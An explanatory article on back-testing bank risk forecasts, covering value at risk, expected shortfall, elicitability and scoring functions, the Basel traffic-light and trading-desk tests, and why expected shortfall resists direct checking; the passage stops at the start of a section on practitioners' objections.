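# Back-testing risk forecasts when the forecast statistic is not elicitable

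## What a risk forecast says and how it can be checked

Banks that trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives forecast the risk of those holdings every working day. The forecasts help determine how much capital regulators make a bank hold against losses, and managers use them to set limits for traders. A back-test checks a series of past forecasts against the outcomes that followed. This is difficult because the bank never observes the risk itself, only the resulting gain or loss.

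A risk forecast describes a property of tomorrow's loss distribution, meaning all the possible losses and their probabilities, but the bank will observe only one loss. Suppose the bank put the chance of losing more than 9 million at 2.5%, and it loses 11 million. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the day unlucky, and one loss isn't enough to tell which. The next day's loss isn't a second draw from the same distribution, because the bank's positions and the market will have changed. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, concludes that a claim about the distribution of one day's return is unfalsifiable on its own. Only an outcome that the forecast had ruled out entirely could refute it, and in practice risk models don't rule out any outcome.

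What a supervisor can judge is the record. Nobody can say whether "30% chance of rain" was the right forecast for last Tuesday, but if it rained on 60% of the days that carried that forecast, something is wrong with the forecaster. Back-tests apply the same idea to losses. (Davis would rather call the activity "monitoring", since nobody re-runs the past.)

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

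L denotes the loss over one day, with gains counted as negative losses. The tail probability α is small, 0.025 in the main example. Value at risk (VaR, or v) is the loss level that L exceeds with probability α. Expected shortfall (ES, or e) is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes.

Suppose a bank's model generates 200 equally likely scenarios for tomorrow. The worst 2.5% of them are the worst five, with losses of 10, 12, 14, 18 and 31 million, and the sixth-worst loss is 9 million. VaR is then 9 million, because exactly five scenarios in 200 exceed it. ES is the average of the five, 17 million. The same number comes out of a formula that links the two measures:

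e = v + (1/α) × E[max(L − v, 0)]

Here E is the expected value, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The losses in the five scenarios exceed VaR by 1, 3, 5, 9 and 22 million. These excesses total 40 million, which averages 0.2 million over all 200 scenarios. Dividing by 0.025 gives 8 million, and adding the VaR of 9 million gives 17 million.

A trading year has about 250 days. If the VaR forecasts are right, the bank should expect 250 × 0.025 = 6.25 exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the forecast VaR. If the loss distribution stayed the same all year, ES would be the average loss to expect on those days. In reality the distribution changes, so the loss on each exception has to be compared with the VaR and ES for that day.

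Sign conventions, terminology and the way the level is written vary across the literature. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, counts profits as positive, while Davis counts losses as positive and calls ES "CVaR" (conditional value at risk). Many authors write the level as 97.5% where others write 2.5%. In all formulas below, losses are positive and α is the tail probability.

Regulators long relied on VaR, at the stricter level of α = 0.01. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), a proposal, gives the reasons for leaving it. The committee is an international group of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators put into their own rules. VaR does not reflect how large the losses beyond the threshold are. If the loss in the worst scenario above rises from 31 million to 131 million, VaR stays at 9 million, while ES rises from 17 to 37 million.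 A trader working under a VaR limit can therefore sell insurance against rare disasters and collect the premiums without changing the VaR.

The other complaint is that VaR can fail to recognize the benefit of diversification. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, list subadditivity among the properties that a risk measure ought to have, which means that the risk of two positions held together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR can violate this. Suppose two independent bonds each lose 100 with probability 2% and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.025, each bond alone has a VaR of zero, because the probability of a loss is below 2.5%. The probability that at least one bond loses is 3.96%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, more than the sum of the separate VaRs. ES is 80 for each bond and 101.6 for the pair, well below the sum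 of 160, so it does reflect the benefit of diversification.

The Basel Committee chose 97.5% for ES (α = 0.025) because it captures a broadly similar level of risk to VaR at 99%. For a normal distribution with mean zero, ES at α = 0.025 is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at α = 0.01 is 2.33. *Calculation of expected shortfall*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires a bank that uses its own models to compute ES at the 97.5% level every day, for the whole bank and for each trading desk the models cover. Although ES is used to set capital, the definition of backtesting in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA are risk-weighted assets, the total against which regulators set capital) has banks compare their daily profits and losses with VaR.

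### False alarms and power

A back-test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, state this hypothesis for the usual kind of back-test as "The risk measurement procedure is correct". The test computes a number from the record and rejects the hypothesis if that number would be too surprising under a correct procedure.

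The test can reject a correct model that had a bad year, which is a false alarm, or it can pass a wrong model. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a wrong forecast, so a test with little power passes most wrong models.

For VaR at α = 0.01 over 250 days, the Basel Committee tabulates how often a back-test rejects a correct model and how often it accepts a faulty one. If the test rejects any model with five or more exceptions, it rejects a correct model in 10.8% of cases. A model whose VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 3% of days instead of 1% passes in 12.8% of cases, so the test's power against it is 87.2%. The power is only 56.1% against a model with exceptions on 2% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven exceptions reduces false rejections to 1.4%, but the model with 3% then passes 37.5% of the time. No cut-off makes both errors small for every faulty model worth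 catching, because there are too few exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book* points out that a single additional exception can substantially change a statistic based on only a handful of them.

Passing a back-test is weak evidence that a risk forecast is correct. Nolde and Ziegel compare such tests to goodness-of-fit tests, which can show that a model is wrong but cannot certify that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require controlling the test's power against every way a model can be wrong, and there are far too many.

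### Scoring functions and elicitability

Besides counting exceptions, one can use a record of forecasts and outcomes by penalising each forecast according to how far it was from the outcome, then averaging the penalties. A scoring function S(x, L) gives the penalty for a forecast x and an outcome L, so lower scores are better. A familiar example is squared error, (x − L)².

The right scoring function depends on which statistic the forecaster was asked to forecast. For example, a position that loses nothing with probability 0.9 and 10 million with probability 0.1 has a mean loss of 1 million. In millions, a forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, while forecasts of 0 and 2 both have 10. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean for every distribution with a finite variance. Expected absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, is lowest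 at the median, which is 0 here. It is 1.8 for a forecast of 1 and 1.0 for a forecast of 0, so under absolute error a forecaster who reports the mean scores worse than one who reports zero.

Common error measures can rank an uninformed forecaster above one who knows the true process. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean for each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05, and an optimist always forecast 5. The statistician had a lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The optimist did best on a third common measure, the error relative to the forecast.

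Gneiting's remedy is to name the statistic in advance and use only scoring functions suited to it. A scoring function is strictly consistent for a statistic if its expected value is lowest only at the true value of that statistic, whatever the distribution. A statistic is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. The idea dates back to Osband's work in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the term "elicitable" in 2008.

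The mean is elicitable, by squared error. So is any quantile (the level below which a given share of outcomes falls), and therefore VaR, which is the 97.5% quantile of the loss when α = 0.025. The scoring function for VaR is an absolute error with unequal weights:

- α × (v − L) if the loss stays at or below the forecast
- (1 − α) × (L − v) if the loss exceeds it

If the forecast is 9 million, the penalty is 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 for a loss of 4 million and 0.975 × 5 = 4.875 for a loss of 14 million. Both losses differ from the forecast by 5 million, but the second penalty is 39 times as large.

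With these weights, VaR minimizes the expected score. Let p be the true probability that L exceeds v, and suppose v rises slightly. The penalty grows at rate α on days without an exception, which have probability 1 − p, and shrinks at rate 1 − α on days with one. The expected score therefore changes at rate (1 − p)α − p(1 − α) = α − p. A higher forecast lowers the expected score when p is above α and raises it when p is below α, so the minimum is where p = α, which is the definition of VaR.

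The words "whatever the distribution" matter in the definition. If losses always followed a normal distribution with mean zero, ES would equal 1.19 times VaR, and anyone could score an ES forecast by dividing it by 1.19 and applying the VaR score. But trading losses do not all follow one family of distributions, and using a scoring function that works only if they do means assuming part of what the back-test is meant to check. Elicitability therefore always refers to a wide class of distributions.

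### Identification functions

Average scores are useful for ranking two forecasters who faced the same days, but much less useful for judging whether either was right. In the example with the 10 million loss, even the perfect forecast had an expected squared error of 9, because the outcome varies. The best attainable score depends on the position and can't be known without the true distribution, so an average score of 9 could belong to a perfect forecaster or a poor one.

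An identification function avoids this problem. It is also a function V(x, L) of forecast and outcome, but its expected value is zero exactly when the forecast is correct. For the mean, it is the error x − L. For VaR, it equals α (0.025) on a day without an exception and α − 1 (−0.975) on a day with one. Because a correct forecast gives an expected value of zero under every distribution, a supervisor can add up the daily values even though the distribution changes from day to day. Over 250 days the VaR values add up to 6.25 minus the number of exceptions, so counting exceptions is equivalent to summing the identification function for VaR. A total well below zero indicates that the forecasts were too low. The back-test has to set how far below zero is enough, because even a correct model's count typically differs from 6.25 by two or three in a year.

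The slope of a scoring function, meaning the rate at which the penalty changes as the forecast rises, is an identification function. A smooth curve has zero slope at its lowest point, so if the expected score is lowest at the true value, the expected slope is zero there. For squared error the slope is 2(x − L), which is twice the plain error and has an expected value of zero at the same forecast. For the VaR score the slope is α without an exception and α − 1 with one, which is the identification function above.

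| Statistic | Scoring function | Its slope in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, x | (x − L)² | 2(x − L) |
| VaR, v | α(v − L) if L ≤ v; (1 − α)(L − v) if L > v | α if L < v; α − 1 if L > v |

Gneiting calls the connection between scoring functions and identification functions Osband's principle. It can also be used to construct scoring functions, since multiplying an identification function by any positive weight that depends only on the forecast, then integrating, often gives another valid scoring function. The mean and VaR each have many valid scoring functions, and two that are valid for the same statistic can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently.

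A table of this kind has no row for ES on its own because ES is not elicitable. Gneiting proved that no scoring function has its lowest expected value at the true ES for every distribution in a wide class. Ziegel's 2017 slides, *Higher order elicitability*, also list ES as not elicitable, next to the variance. The lack of such a scoring function raises the question of whether forecasts of ES can still be judged by their record.

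## How banks back-test their forecasts and what regulators require

Banks have long back-tested VaR, and supervisors tie capital requirements to the results. The Basel Committee set out the method in January 1996 in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, and the core of the method has changed little since.

### The daily count

Each evening the bank runs its positions through its risk model, which produces a VaR for the next day. A day later it compares that VaR with its actual gain or loss. Supervisors look at the number of exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the VaR, over the last 250 trading days.

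Traders buy and sell during the day, but the forecast assumes that they don't. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the Basel rules on back-testing, therefore requires banks to calculate profit and loss in two ways. Hypothetical profit and loss is the change in value of yesterday's closing positions at today's prices. Actual profit and loss also includes the day's trading. If a desk closes on Monday with 100 million in bonds and sells half of them on Tuesday morning, just before prices fall 2%, its hypothetical loss is 2 million and its actual loss is 1 million.

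The hypothetical result is the cleaner test of the forecast, because intraday trading can cause a loss that the model is not designed to predict. The actual result can show that trading adds more risk than the model allows for, even if the bank has calculated its VaR properly. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these reasons for requiring both. It also warns that steady fee income could hide a weak model, and the rules exclude fees and commissions from both results. The bank counts the two kinds of exception separately and reports the larger total, so a bank with four actual and six hypothetical exceptions reports six.

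A day on which the bank can't compute the VaR or its profit or loss also counts as an exception, so the bank has no incentive to lose unfavourable data. The supervisor may let the bank disregard an exception only if the loss comes from a risk factor with too few observed prices to model, and the separate capital the bank holds for that factor is larger than the whole loss. For example, if the loss is 1.5 million and the VaR is 1 million, separate capital of 0.8 million is not enough, even though it covers the 0.5 million by which the loss exceeds the VaR.

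### Why counting needs no model

If the VaR forecasts are right, exceptions occur independently, with probability α each day. This holds even if the bank held shares on Monday and currency options on Tuesday, and whether markets were calm or volatile, because a correct VaR accounts for changes in both the portfolio and the market.

The tosses are also independent. The bank makes Tuesday's forecast knowing Monday's result, so if the forecast is right, the chance of an exception on Tuesday is α whether or not Monday brought one. The number of exceptions in n days therefore follows the binomial distribution:

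P(k exceptions) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × α^k × (1 − α)^(n − k)

With α = 0.01 and n = 250, the chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, and the chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. Nothing in the calculation refers to the shape of the loss distribution, so a supervisor who knows nothing about the bank's model can still test its VaR. (There is a small catch. If losses come in lumps, as with the bonds that lose either 100 or nothing, the chance of exceeding a correct VaR can be below α.)

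The distribution of the size of losses beyond VaR is not universal because it depends on how heavy the tail is, and the heaviness of the tail is a large part of what a test of ES would have to measure.

### The traffic light

The Basel Committee places a bank in one of three zones according to the number of days on which its loss exceeded its bank-wide 99% VaR. That number also determines a multiplier on the capital that the bank must hold. The middle zone is amber in the current text, though many writers call it yellow.

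| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the VaR is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution. Amber starts at the count where the probability of that many exceptions or fewer, for an accurate model, reaches 95%, and red where it reaches 99.99%. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. In the amber zone, the Committee wants the supervisor to ask for more information about the model before acting. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model.

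The Committee's tables also give the chance that a faulty model lands in each zone:

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red light is strong evidence against a model, but a bank whose losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should gets a red light in only 3% of years.

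The effect on capital is easiest to see with a round number. Suppose the bank's ES charge has averaged 200 million over the last 60 days. Leaving aside the separate charges for defaults and for risk factors that the bank can't model, it needs 300 million of capital in the green zone, 340 million with five exceptions and 400 million with ten. (If the latest daily charge, without the multiplier, is higher than the multiplied average, the latest charge applies.)

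The increases in the multiplier are close to what a normal distribution implies. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the supposed 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR. For a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times the 98% quantile, and multiplying the base multiplier of 1.5 by 1.13 gives 1.70, the multiplier for five exceptions. The same calculation for six to ten exceptions matches the rest of the schedule to within 0.02. The Committee says that concern about fat tails, meaning extreme losses more frequent than under a normal distribution, was an important factor in setting the increments, but by this calculation they include very little extra allowance for fat tails.

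### Clusters, and what banks' records show

The traffic light test counts exceptions regardless of when they happen. Five spread over a year and five in one week both give a multiplier of 1.70, though the cluster suggests a model that did not adjust to a change in the market. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, proposed a test that detects such clustering. It compares how often an exception occurs the day after another exception with how often one occurs the day after an ordinary day. Under a correct model, the two rates differ only by chance.

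If five exceptions occur in a row in the middle of a 250-day period, another exception follows four of the five exception days (80%) but only one of the 244 ordinary days (0.4%). Christoffersen's statistic is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods, one that allows these shares to differ and one that forces them to be equal. Here it is about 31, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If no two of the five exceptions fall on consecutive days, the statistic is about 0.2. Christoffersen also adds it to a similar statistic for the total count, which gives a joint test of frequency and independence. The Basel rules don't require a test for clusters, but they allow banks to run other tests.

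Exceptions often cluster because many VaR models weight past data equally. A 99% VaR taken from the last 250 days is near the third-worst loss of the year. If volatility suddenly doubles and losses are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding the old VaR rises from 1% to 12%, so the bank should expect an exception every eight days or so until enough large losses have entered the window. The Basel desk-level test has this delay because it requires a VaR based on the latest 12 months of data, equally weighted. A bank may not rescale past returns at its own discretion to shorten that window, but it may scale them up to reflect recent stress, only after notifying the supervisor.

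Studies of banks have found, as expected, too few exceptions in quiet years and then a burst of them. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the daily VaR forecasts and trading results of six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. The forecasts were conservative overall, but the exceptions clustered in the market turmoil of August to October 1998, and some were very large.

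Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, collected 7,354 trading days of data from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian banks. A correct 99% VaR would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were two. The forecasts were far too high, yet the traffic light would have stayed green throughout, because it penalises only VaR that is too low. Such high forecasts also make a back-test close to useless as an early warning, because risk can grow a great deal before an exception occurs.

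*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) compares large banks' own VaR with simpler benchmarks estimated from the banks' trading revenues. The banks' VaR was highly conservative before the crisis, but during it exceptions were excessive and clustered. Benchmarks that updated their volatility estimates every day had fewer exceptions in the crisis and no clustering, so at least part of the failure was avoidable and came from models that reacted too slowly.

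Supervisors responded to the 2008 financial crisis mainly by changing the capital formula. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that banks had held too little capital for the losses of 2007 to 2009. In July 2009 the Committee added a second charge, a VaR calculated as if markets were in a period of stress, and then began a longer review that led to ES.

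When markets fell at the start of the Covid pandemic in March 2020, exceptions were about to raise multipliers at many banks just as supervisors wanted those banks to keep trading. In April, the European Central Bank compensated by letting banks reduce the part of the multiplier that supervisors set. In June, an EU law allowed supervisors to leave out exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that didn't come from a deficiency in the model. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let firms offset the increase against other market-risk charges.

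There is a decent argument for this leniency, because the binomial table treats a bank's 250 days as independent evidence, and a shock that hits every bank in the same week does little to show which models are bad. But back-tests get little useful data outside such shocks, and weak models are likely to produce their exceptions in the same years that supervisors forgive them. Moving to ES does not remove this difficulty. Risk.net's *FRTB comes too late for Covid crisis* reported that back-testing would still have been a problem if the new rules, produced by the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), had been in force. During "significant cross-border financial market stress", those rules allow supervisors to let trading desks keep their models despite many exceptions, provided the desks update the models as quickly as practicable.

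### Capital from ES, tests on VaR

Under the new rules the capital charge starts from ES at the 97.5% level, but it is not a forecast of tomorrow's losses. The Basel Committee has banks calculate ES over ten days or more, with horizons of up to 120 days for positions that are hard to sell. They must also calculate it as if the worst 12 months since at least 2007 were happening again. Data that go back so far exist only for some risk factors, so the bank combines three figures:

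e(capital) = e(reduced set, stress) × e(full set, now) / e(reduced set, now)

The reduced set contains the risk factors with a long enough history. If ES for the reduced set is 48 million in the stress period and 16 million now, and ES for the full set is 20 million now, the bank gets 48 × 20 / 16 = 60 million. The ratio of the two current figures, here 20 / 16, can't go below 1. The bank then averages the ES of its whole modelled portfolio with the sum of separate ES figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, which limits the credit it gets for diversification.

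No series of daily losses could show whether the 60 million was right, because it describes conditions in a year other than the present one. A supervisor can only check the model that produces it, using present-day data and a one-day horizon. The back-test uses VaR, at the 99% level for the whole bank and at both 97.5% and 99% for each trading desk. A desk is a group of traders with a defined strategy. The Committee made it the unit of approval so that supervisors could withdraw approval for one desk's model without disrupting the whole bank's capital.

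A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or 30 at the 97.5% level in 12 months. It must then use the standardised approach, a formula with weights set by the regulator. A correct model should produce 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions, so the limits are generous. The Committee's binomial table allows one to work out how generous. If losses exceed a desk's 99% VaR on 4% of days, four times too often, the desk still stays within the limit of 12 in 79.5% of years. At 5% it stays within the limit in 51.8% of years. The limit at the 97.5% level may catch some of these desks, but that depends on how the model errs there, and 30 exceptions is nearly five times the expected number. (Testing VaR at more levels, as a stand-in for ES, is a proposal that several researchers have taken further.)

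Desks must also pass the profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks something different. A risk model usually uses fewer risk factors and simpler pricing than the systems that traders use, and the test measures how much this matters. Every day the bank calculates the desk's hypothetical profit or loss with the traders' pricing, and again with the risk model's pricing and risk factors. After 250 days it compares the two series in two ways:

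- The Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best in each series and measures how closely the rankings agree.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance takes every possible level of profit or loss, compares the share of days at or below it in the two series, and records the largest gap.

A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the distance below 0.09, red if the correlation is below 0.70 or the distance above 0.12, and amber otherwise. Over 250 days, a distance of 0.12 means that the number of days at or below some level differs by 30 between the two series. Red desks must use the standardised approach, and can return to their own models only with a green result and an acceptable back-test. Amber desks keep their models, but the bank must hold extra capital.

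The Committee's 2013 proposal had a pass-or-fail version of the attribution test, with statistics based on the mean and variance of the unexplained profit and loss. In 2019 the Committee replaced those statistics because it wanted to separate good models from bad ones more reliably, and it added the amber zone to soften the jump in capital. The attribution test involves no forecast. It checks whether the model would have valued the day's price moves correctly, so a model with perfect pricing and a very poor estimate of volatility would pass. The VaR back-test has to detect that failure.

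The rules also require at least 10% of a bank's market-risk capital to come from desks that pass both tests. A bank that falls below this minimum can no longer use internal models.

### Where the rules are in force

ICMA, a trade association for the bond markets, gives the original start date of the new rules as 1 January 2019 in *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*. The Committee postponed its own start date to 2022 and then, in March 2020, to 1 January 2023.

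The EU postponed the start by the full two years its law allowed, to 1 January 2027. On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted a further measure for the three years to the end of 2029. MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) explains that banks may apply a multiplier that cancels out increases in capital under the new rules. This multiplier is unrelated to the one in the traffic light. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes the measure less exactly, as a delay. The European Parliament and the member states had three months to object, with three more on request.

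In the Basel Committee's data from 37 banks at the end of 2017, the new rules would have moderately raised market risk's share of total risk-weighted assets, from 4.4% to 5.3%. The Commission was worried about competition, and told banks that the measure would "preserve a level playing field" while it watched what other large jurisdictions did.

More changes may follow, including to the tests themselves. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would start work on new rules later in the year. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in November that a workshop in mid-October had discussed changes to the attribution test and the default risk charge. The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts technical rules for EU banks.

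In the UK, the PRA has kept the Basel design, in which banks use ES models with permission granted desk by desk, though respondents to its consultation noted a more risk-sensitive treatment of hard-to-model risk factors in back-testing. In July 2025 the PRA proposed to introduce the market-risk package on 1 January 2027, except for the internal-models part, which would follow on 1 January 2028. The US agencies proposed their version in July 2023. When the Commission adopted its delegated regulation in June 2026, it was still waiting to see how the UK and US would proceed. It expected some major jurisdictions to implement the rules later than 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026).

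The new back-tests may apply to few banks even where the rules take effect. A bank that uses the standardised approach for all its desks does not need an internal model for capital, so it does not need to back-test one. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that the June relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models.

### Why the back-test uses VaR

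The Basel Committee gives no explicit reason, in its back-testing rules or the guidance to them, for testing VaR instead of ES. Its closest argument is that a bank's positions change so much over many days that comparing the capital measure with actual results "would probably not be a meaningful exercise", so the test uses a one-day measure. This is a good reason not to test the capital figure directly, but it doesn't justify choosing a one-day VaR over a one-day ES, which the same model could produce from the same scenarios.

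The Committee explicitly accepts that standard back-tests can't validate one kind of VaR model, the one banks must use for default risk. This VaR is set at the 99.9% level over a year, so if the model is correct, losses should exceed it on average once in a thousand years. The Committee tells banks to rely instead on indirect methods such as stress tests and sensitivity analyses. In its 2013 proposal it also considered ES for default risk, but rejected it because ES at 99.9% might be too unstable. So the lack of a workable back-test has not by itself stopped the Committee from setting capital with a measure.

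For ES, the explanation on record is what regulators told journalists. In *Back-testing expected shortfall*, Carver reports their view that it is enough to keep testing VaR, along with the objection that this leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for changing from VaR to ES.

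## The case that a non-elicitable statistic cannot be back-tested

Many people in finance heard that ES has no scoring function and concluded that nobody can check an ES forecast. Gneiting did not prove anything that strong, but there are serious arguments for that conclusion, and the strongest rest on a simple fact about averages.

### Why no scoring function works for ES

Osband's 1985 thesis gives a condition, called convex level sets, that every elicitable statistic satisfies. If two loss distributions have the same value of the statistic, any mixture of them also has that value. A mixture draws the loss from one distribution with a fixed probability and from the other otherwise.

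Ziegel gives a short proof. Call the distributions F1 and F2, let t be the value they share, and let S be a scoring function whose expected value is lowest only at the true value. For any other forecast x, then,

E1[S(t, L)] < E1[S(x, L)] and E2[S(t, L)] < E2[S(x, L)]

where E1 and E2 are expected values under F1 and F2. If the mixture draws from F1 with probability p, its expected score is the weighted average of the other two:

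Emix[S(x, L)] = p × E1[S(x, L)] + (1 − p) × E2[S(x, L)]

The forecast t scores better than x in both terms on the right, so it also scores better in the sum. It is therefore the best forecast for the mixture, and because the scoring function is strictly consistent, t must be the true value of the statistic for the mixture.

ES does not satisfy the rule. This example uses α = 0.5 to keep the numbers small, so ES is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes.

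| Distribution | Losses | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| F2 | 2 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 3/8 | 1 | 1.25 |

The worst half of F2 consists of the quarter with a loss of 2 and another quarter with no loss, so its average loss is 1. The worst half of the mixture consists of an eighth with a loss of 2 and three eighths with a loss of 1, so its average loss is (0.25 + 0.375) / 0.5 = 1.25.

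A scoring function for ES would have to give the forecast 1 a lower expected score than 1.25 under both F1 and F2. The expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under F1 and F2, so 1 would also have the lower expected score there, even though the ES of the mixture is 1.25. Therefore no such function exists.

The formula e = v + (1/α) × E[max(L − v, 0)] shows where the trouble comes from. With the threshold v held fixed, the right-hand side is a constant plus an expected value, and expected values average neatly when distributions mix. But v is not fixed. It is each distribution's own VaR, which is 1 for F1 and 0 for F2, and VaR happens to be the threshold that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. No single threshold does that for both distributions, so the ES of a mixture is at least the average of the separate ES values and often more. Had F1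 and F2 shared their VaR as well as their ES, the mixture would have kept both. (This is a hint of why VaR and ES are jointly elicitable, as *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves.)

The variance fails in the same way. A loss that is always 0 and a loss that is always 1 both have zero variance, but their equal mixture has a variance of 0.25.

*Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* (Weber, 2006) had identified the flaw in ES before anyone connected it with forecasting. The paper examined whether risk measures are consistent over time, meaning that a position sure to be acceptable tomorrow should be acceptable today. In Weber's example, one position always breaks even. The other produces, with probability α, a result spread evenly between a loss of 1 and a gain of 1, and otherwise a gain of between 1 and 2. Both have an ES of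 zero, so neither needs capital. Suppose a lottery picks the first position with a probability of about 1.3% and the second otherwise. At α = 0.025, the ES of the lottery is about 0.25, so a supervisor who goes by ES would demand capital today for a position that will need none tomorrow, however the lottery turns out.

Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, call it plausible that a random choice between two positions with equal capital requirements should need that same capital. "Plausible" seems the right word, because someone who doesn't yet know which position they will hold faces more uncertainty than someone who does, and a risk measure that requires more capital for this isn't obviously flawed. Whether a capital rule should have this property is therefore debatable, but its absence is more of a problem for someone who has to check forecasts.

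ES remains non-elicitable even when losses are well behaved, because Gneiting's theorem covers mixtures of smooth distributions over a bounded range as well as distributions with a finite number of outcomes, as in the table. Changing the weights on the tail doesn't solve the problem either. Ziegel extended the result to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of VaR at different levels that give worse losses at least as much weight as milder ones. ES is the spectral risk measure that weights the worst α share evenly. The only elicitable one is the mean, which gives the tail no extra weight.

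The lack of a scoring function also affects how banks can build ES models. An analyst can fit a VaR model directly by choosing the parameters with the lowest average VaR score on past data, a method called quantile regression. Ziegel points out that ES has no equivalent method, for the same reason that ES forecasters cannot be ranked.

A statistic must have convex level sets to be elicitable (Osband's condition), but having them is not sufficient. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) gives the mode, the most likely outcome, as an example of a statistic that has convex level sets but is not elicitable.

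### What mixing does to the record

Pooling all the days with a 30% forecast of rain is a fair way to check a weather forecaster, because a probability is a kind of mean, and the mean for the pooled days is the average of the daily means.

The same check can make correct ES forecasts look wrong. Suppose a trading desk holds F1 on half of its days and F2 on the other half. The forecaster knows which it holds each day and always forecasts 1, which is correct in both cases. After 200 days, the desk has lost 1 on each of the 100 F1 days. On the 100 F2 days, it has lost 2 about 25 times and nothing about 75 times. The worst half of this record consists of about 25 losses of 2 and 75 losses of 1, which average about 1.25, so the supervisor concludes that the forecasts were 20% too low. A rival who forecast 1.25 every day would have matched the record despite being wrong every day.

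The same problem arises at α = 0.025 as at the unusual level α = 0.5. Suppose that on some days a desk holds shares, and its loss is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 7.27 million. On other days it has sold disaster insurance, and it loses 42.5 million with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. ES is 17 million on both kinds of day, although VaR is 14.3 million on the first and zero on the second. If the two kinds are equally common, the ES of the pooled losses is about 21 million. Judged against that figure, a forecaster who correctly reports 17 million every day would appear to have underestimated the risk by almost a fifth.

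A small change to the example shows that the supervisor has no better test than pooling if they see only the ES forecasts and the losses.

Let a fair coin decide each morning whether the desk holds F1 or F2. A forecaster who sees the coin should say 1, whichever way it lands. A forecaster who doesn't see the coin is facing the mixture and should say 1.25. Suppose the second forecaster says 1 anyway. That forecast is 20% too low, but the resulting record is of exactly the same kind as the first forecaster's. Both are a column of ones beside losses that are independently 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. Any test computed from these two columns rejects both forecasters with the same probability. If it raises a false alarm against the good one in 5% of cases, its power against the bad one is 5%, after one year or after a thousand. (The same obstacle turns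 up in the theory of e-processes, which are running measures of the evidence against a forecaster.)

This can't happen with VaR. If VaR is the same whichever way the coin lands, the mixture has that VaR too, so a forecaster who never saw the coin and reports the same number is also right. For an elicitable statistic, when two forecasters report the same numbers and face the same losses, seeing the coin doesn't make one right and the other wrong.

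### The practitioners' objection

Gneiting concluded that, without consistent scoring functions, "it remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts", and that this might partly explain why so few people had written about evaluating them. He did not claim that testing ES was impossible. Ziegel explicitly allowed that one can still back-test a single procedure under fixed model assumptions, but argued that one shouldn't use the test results to rank two procedures.

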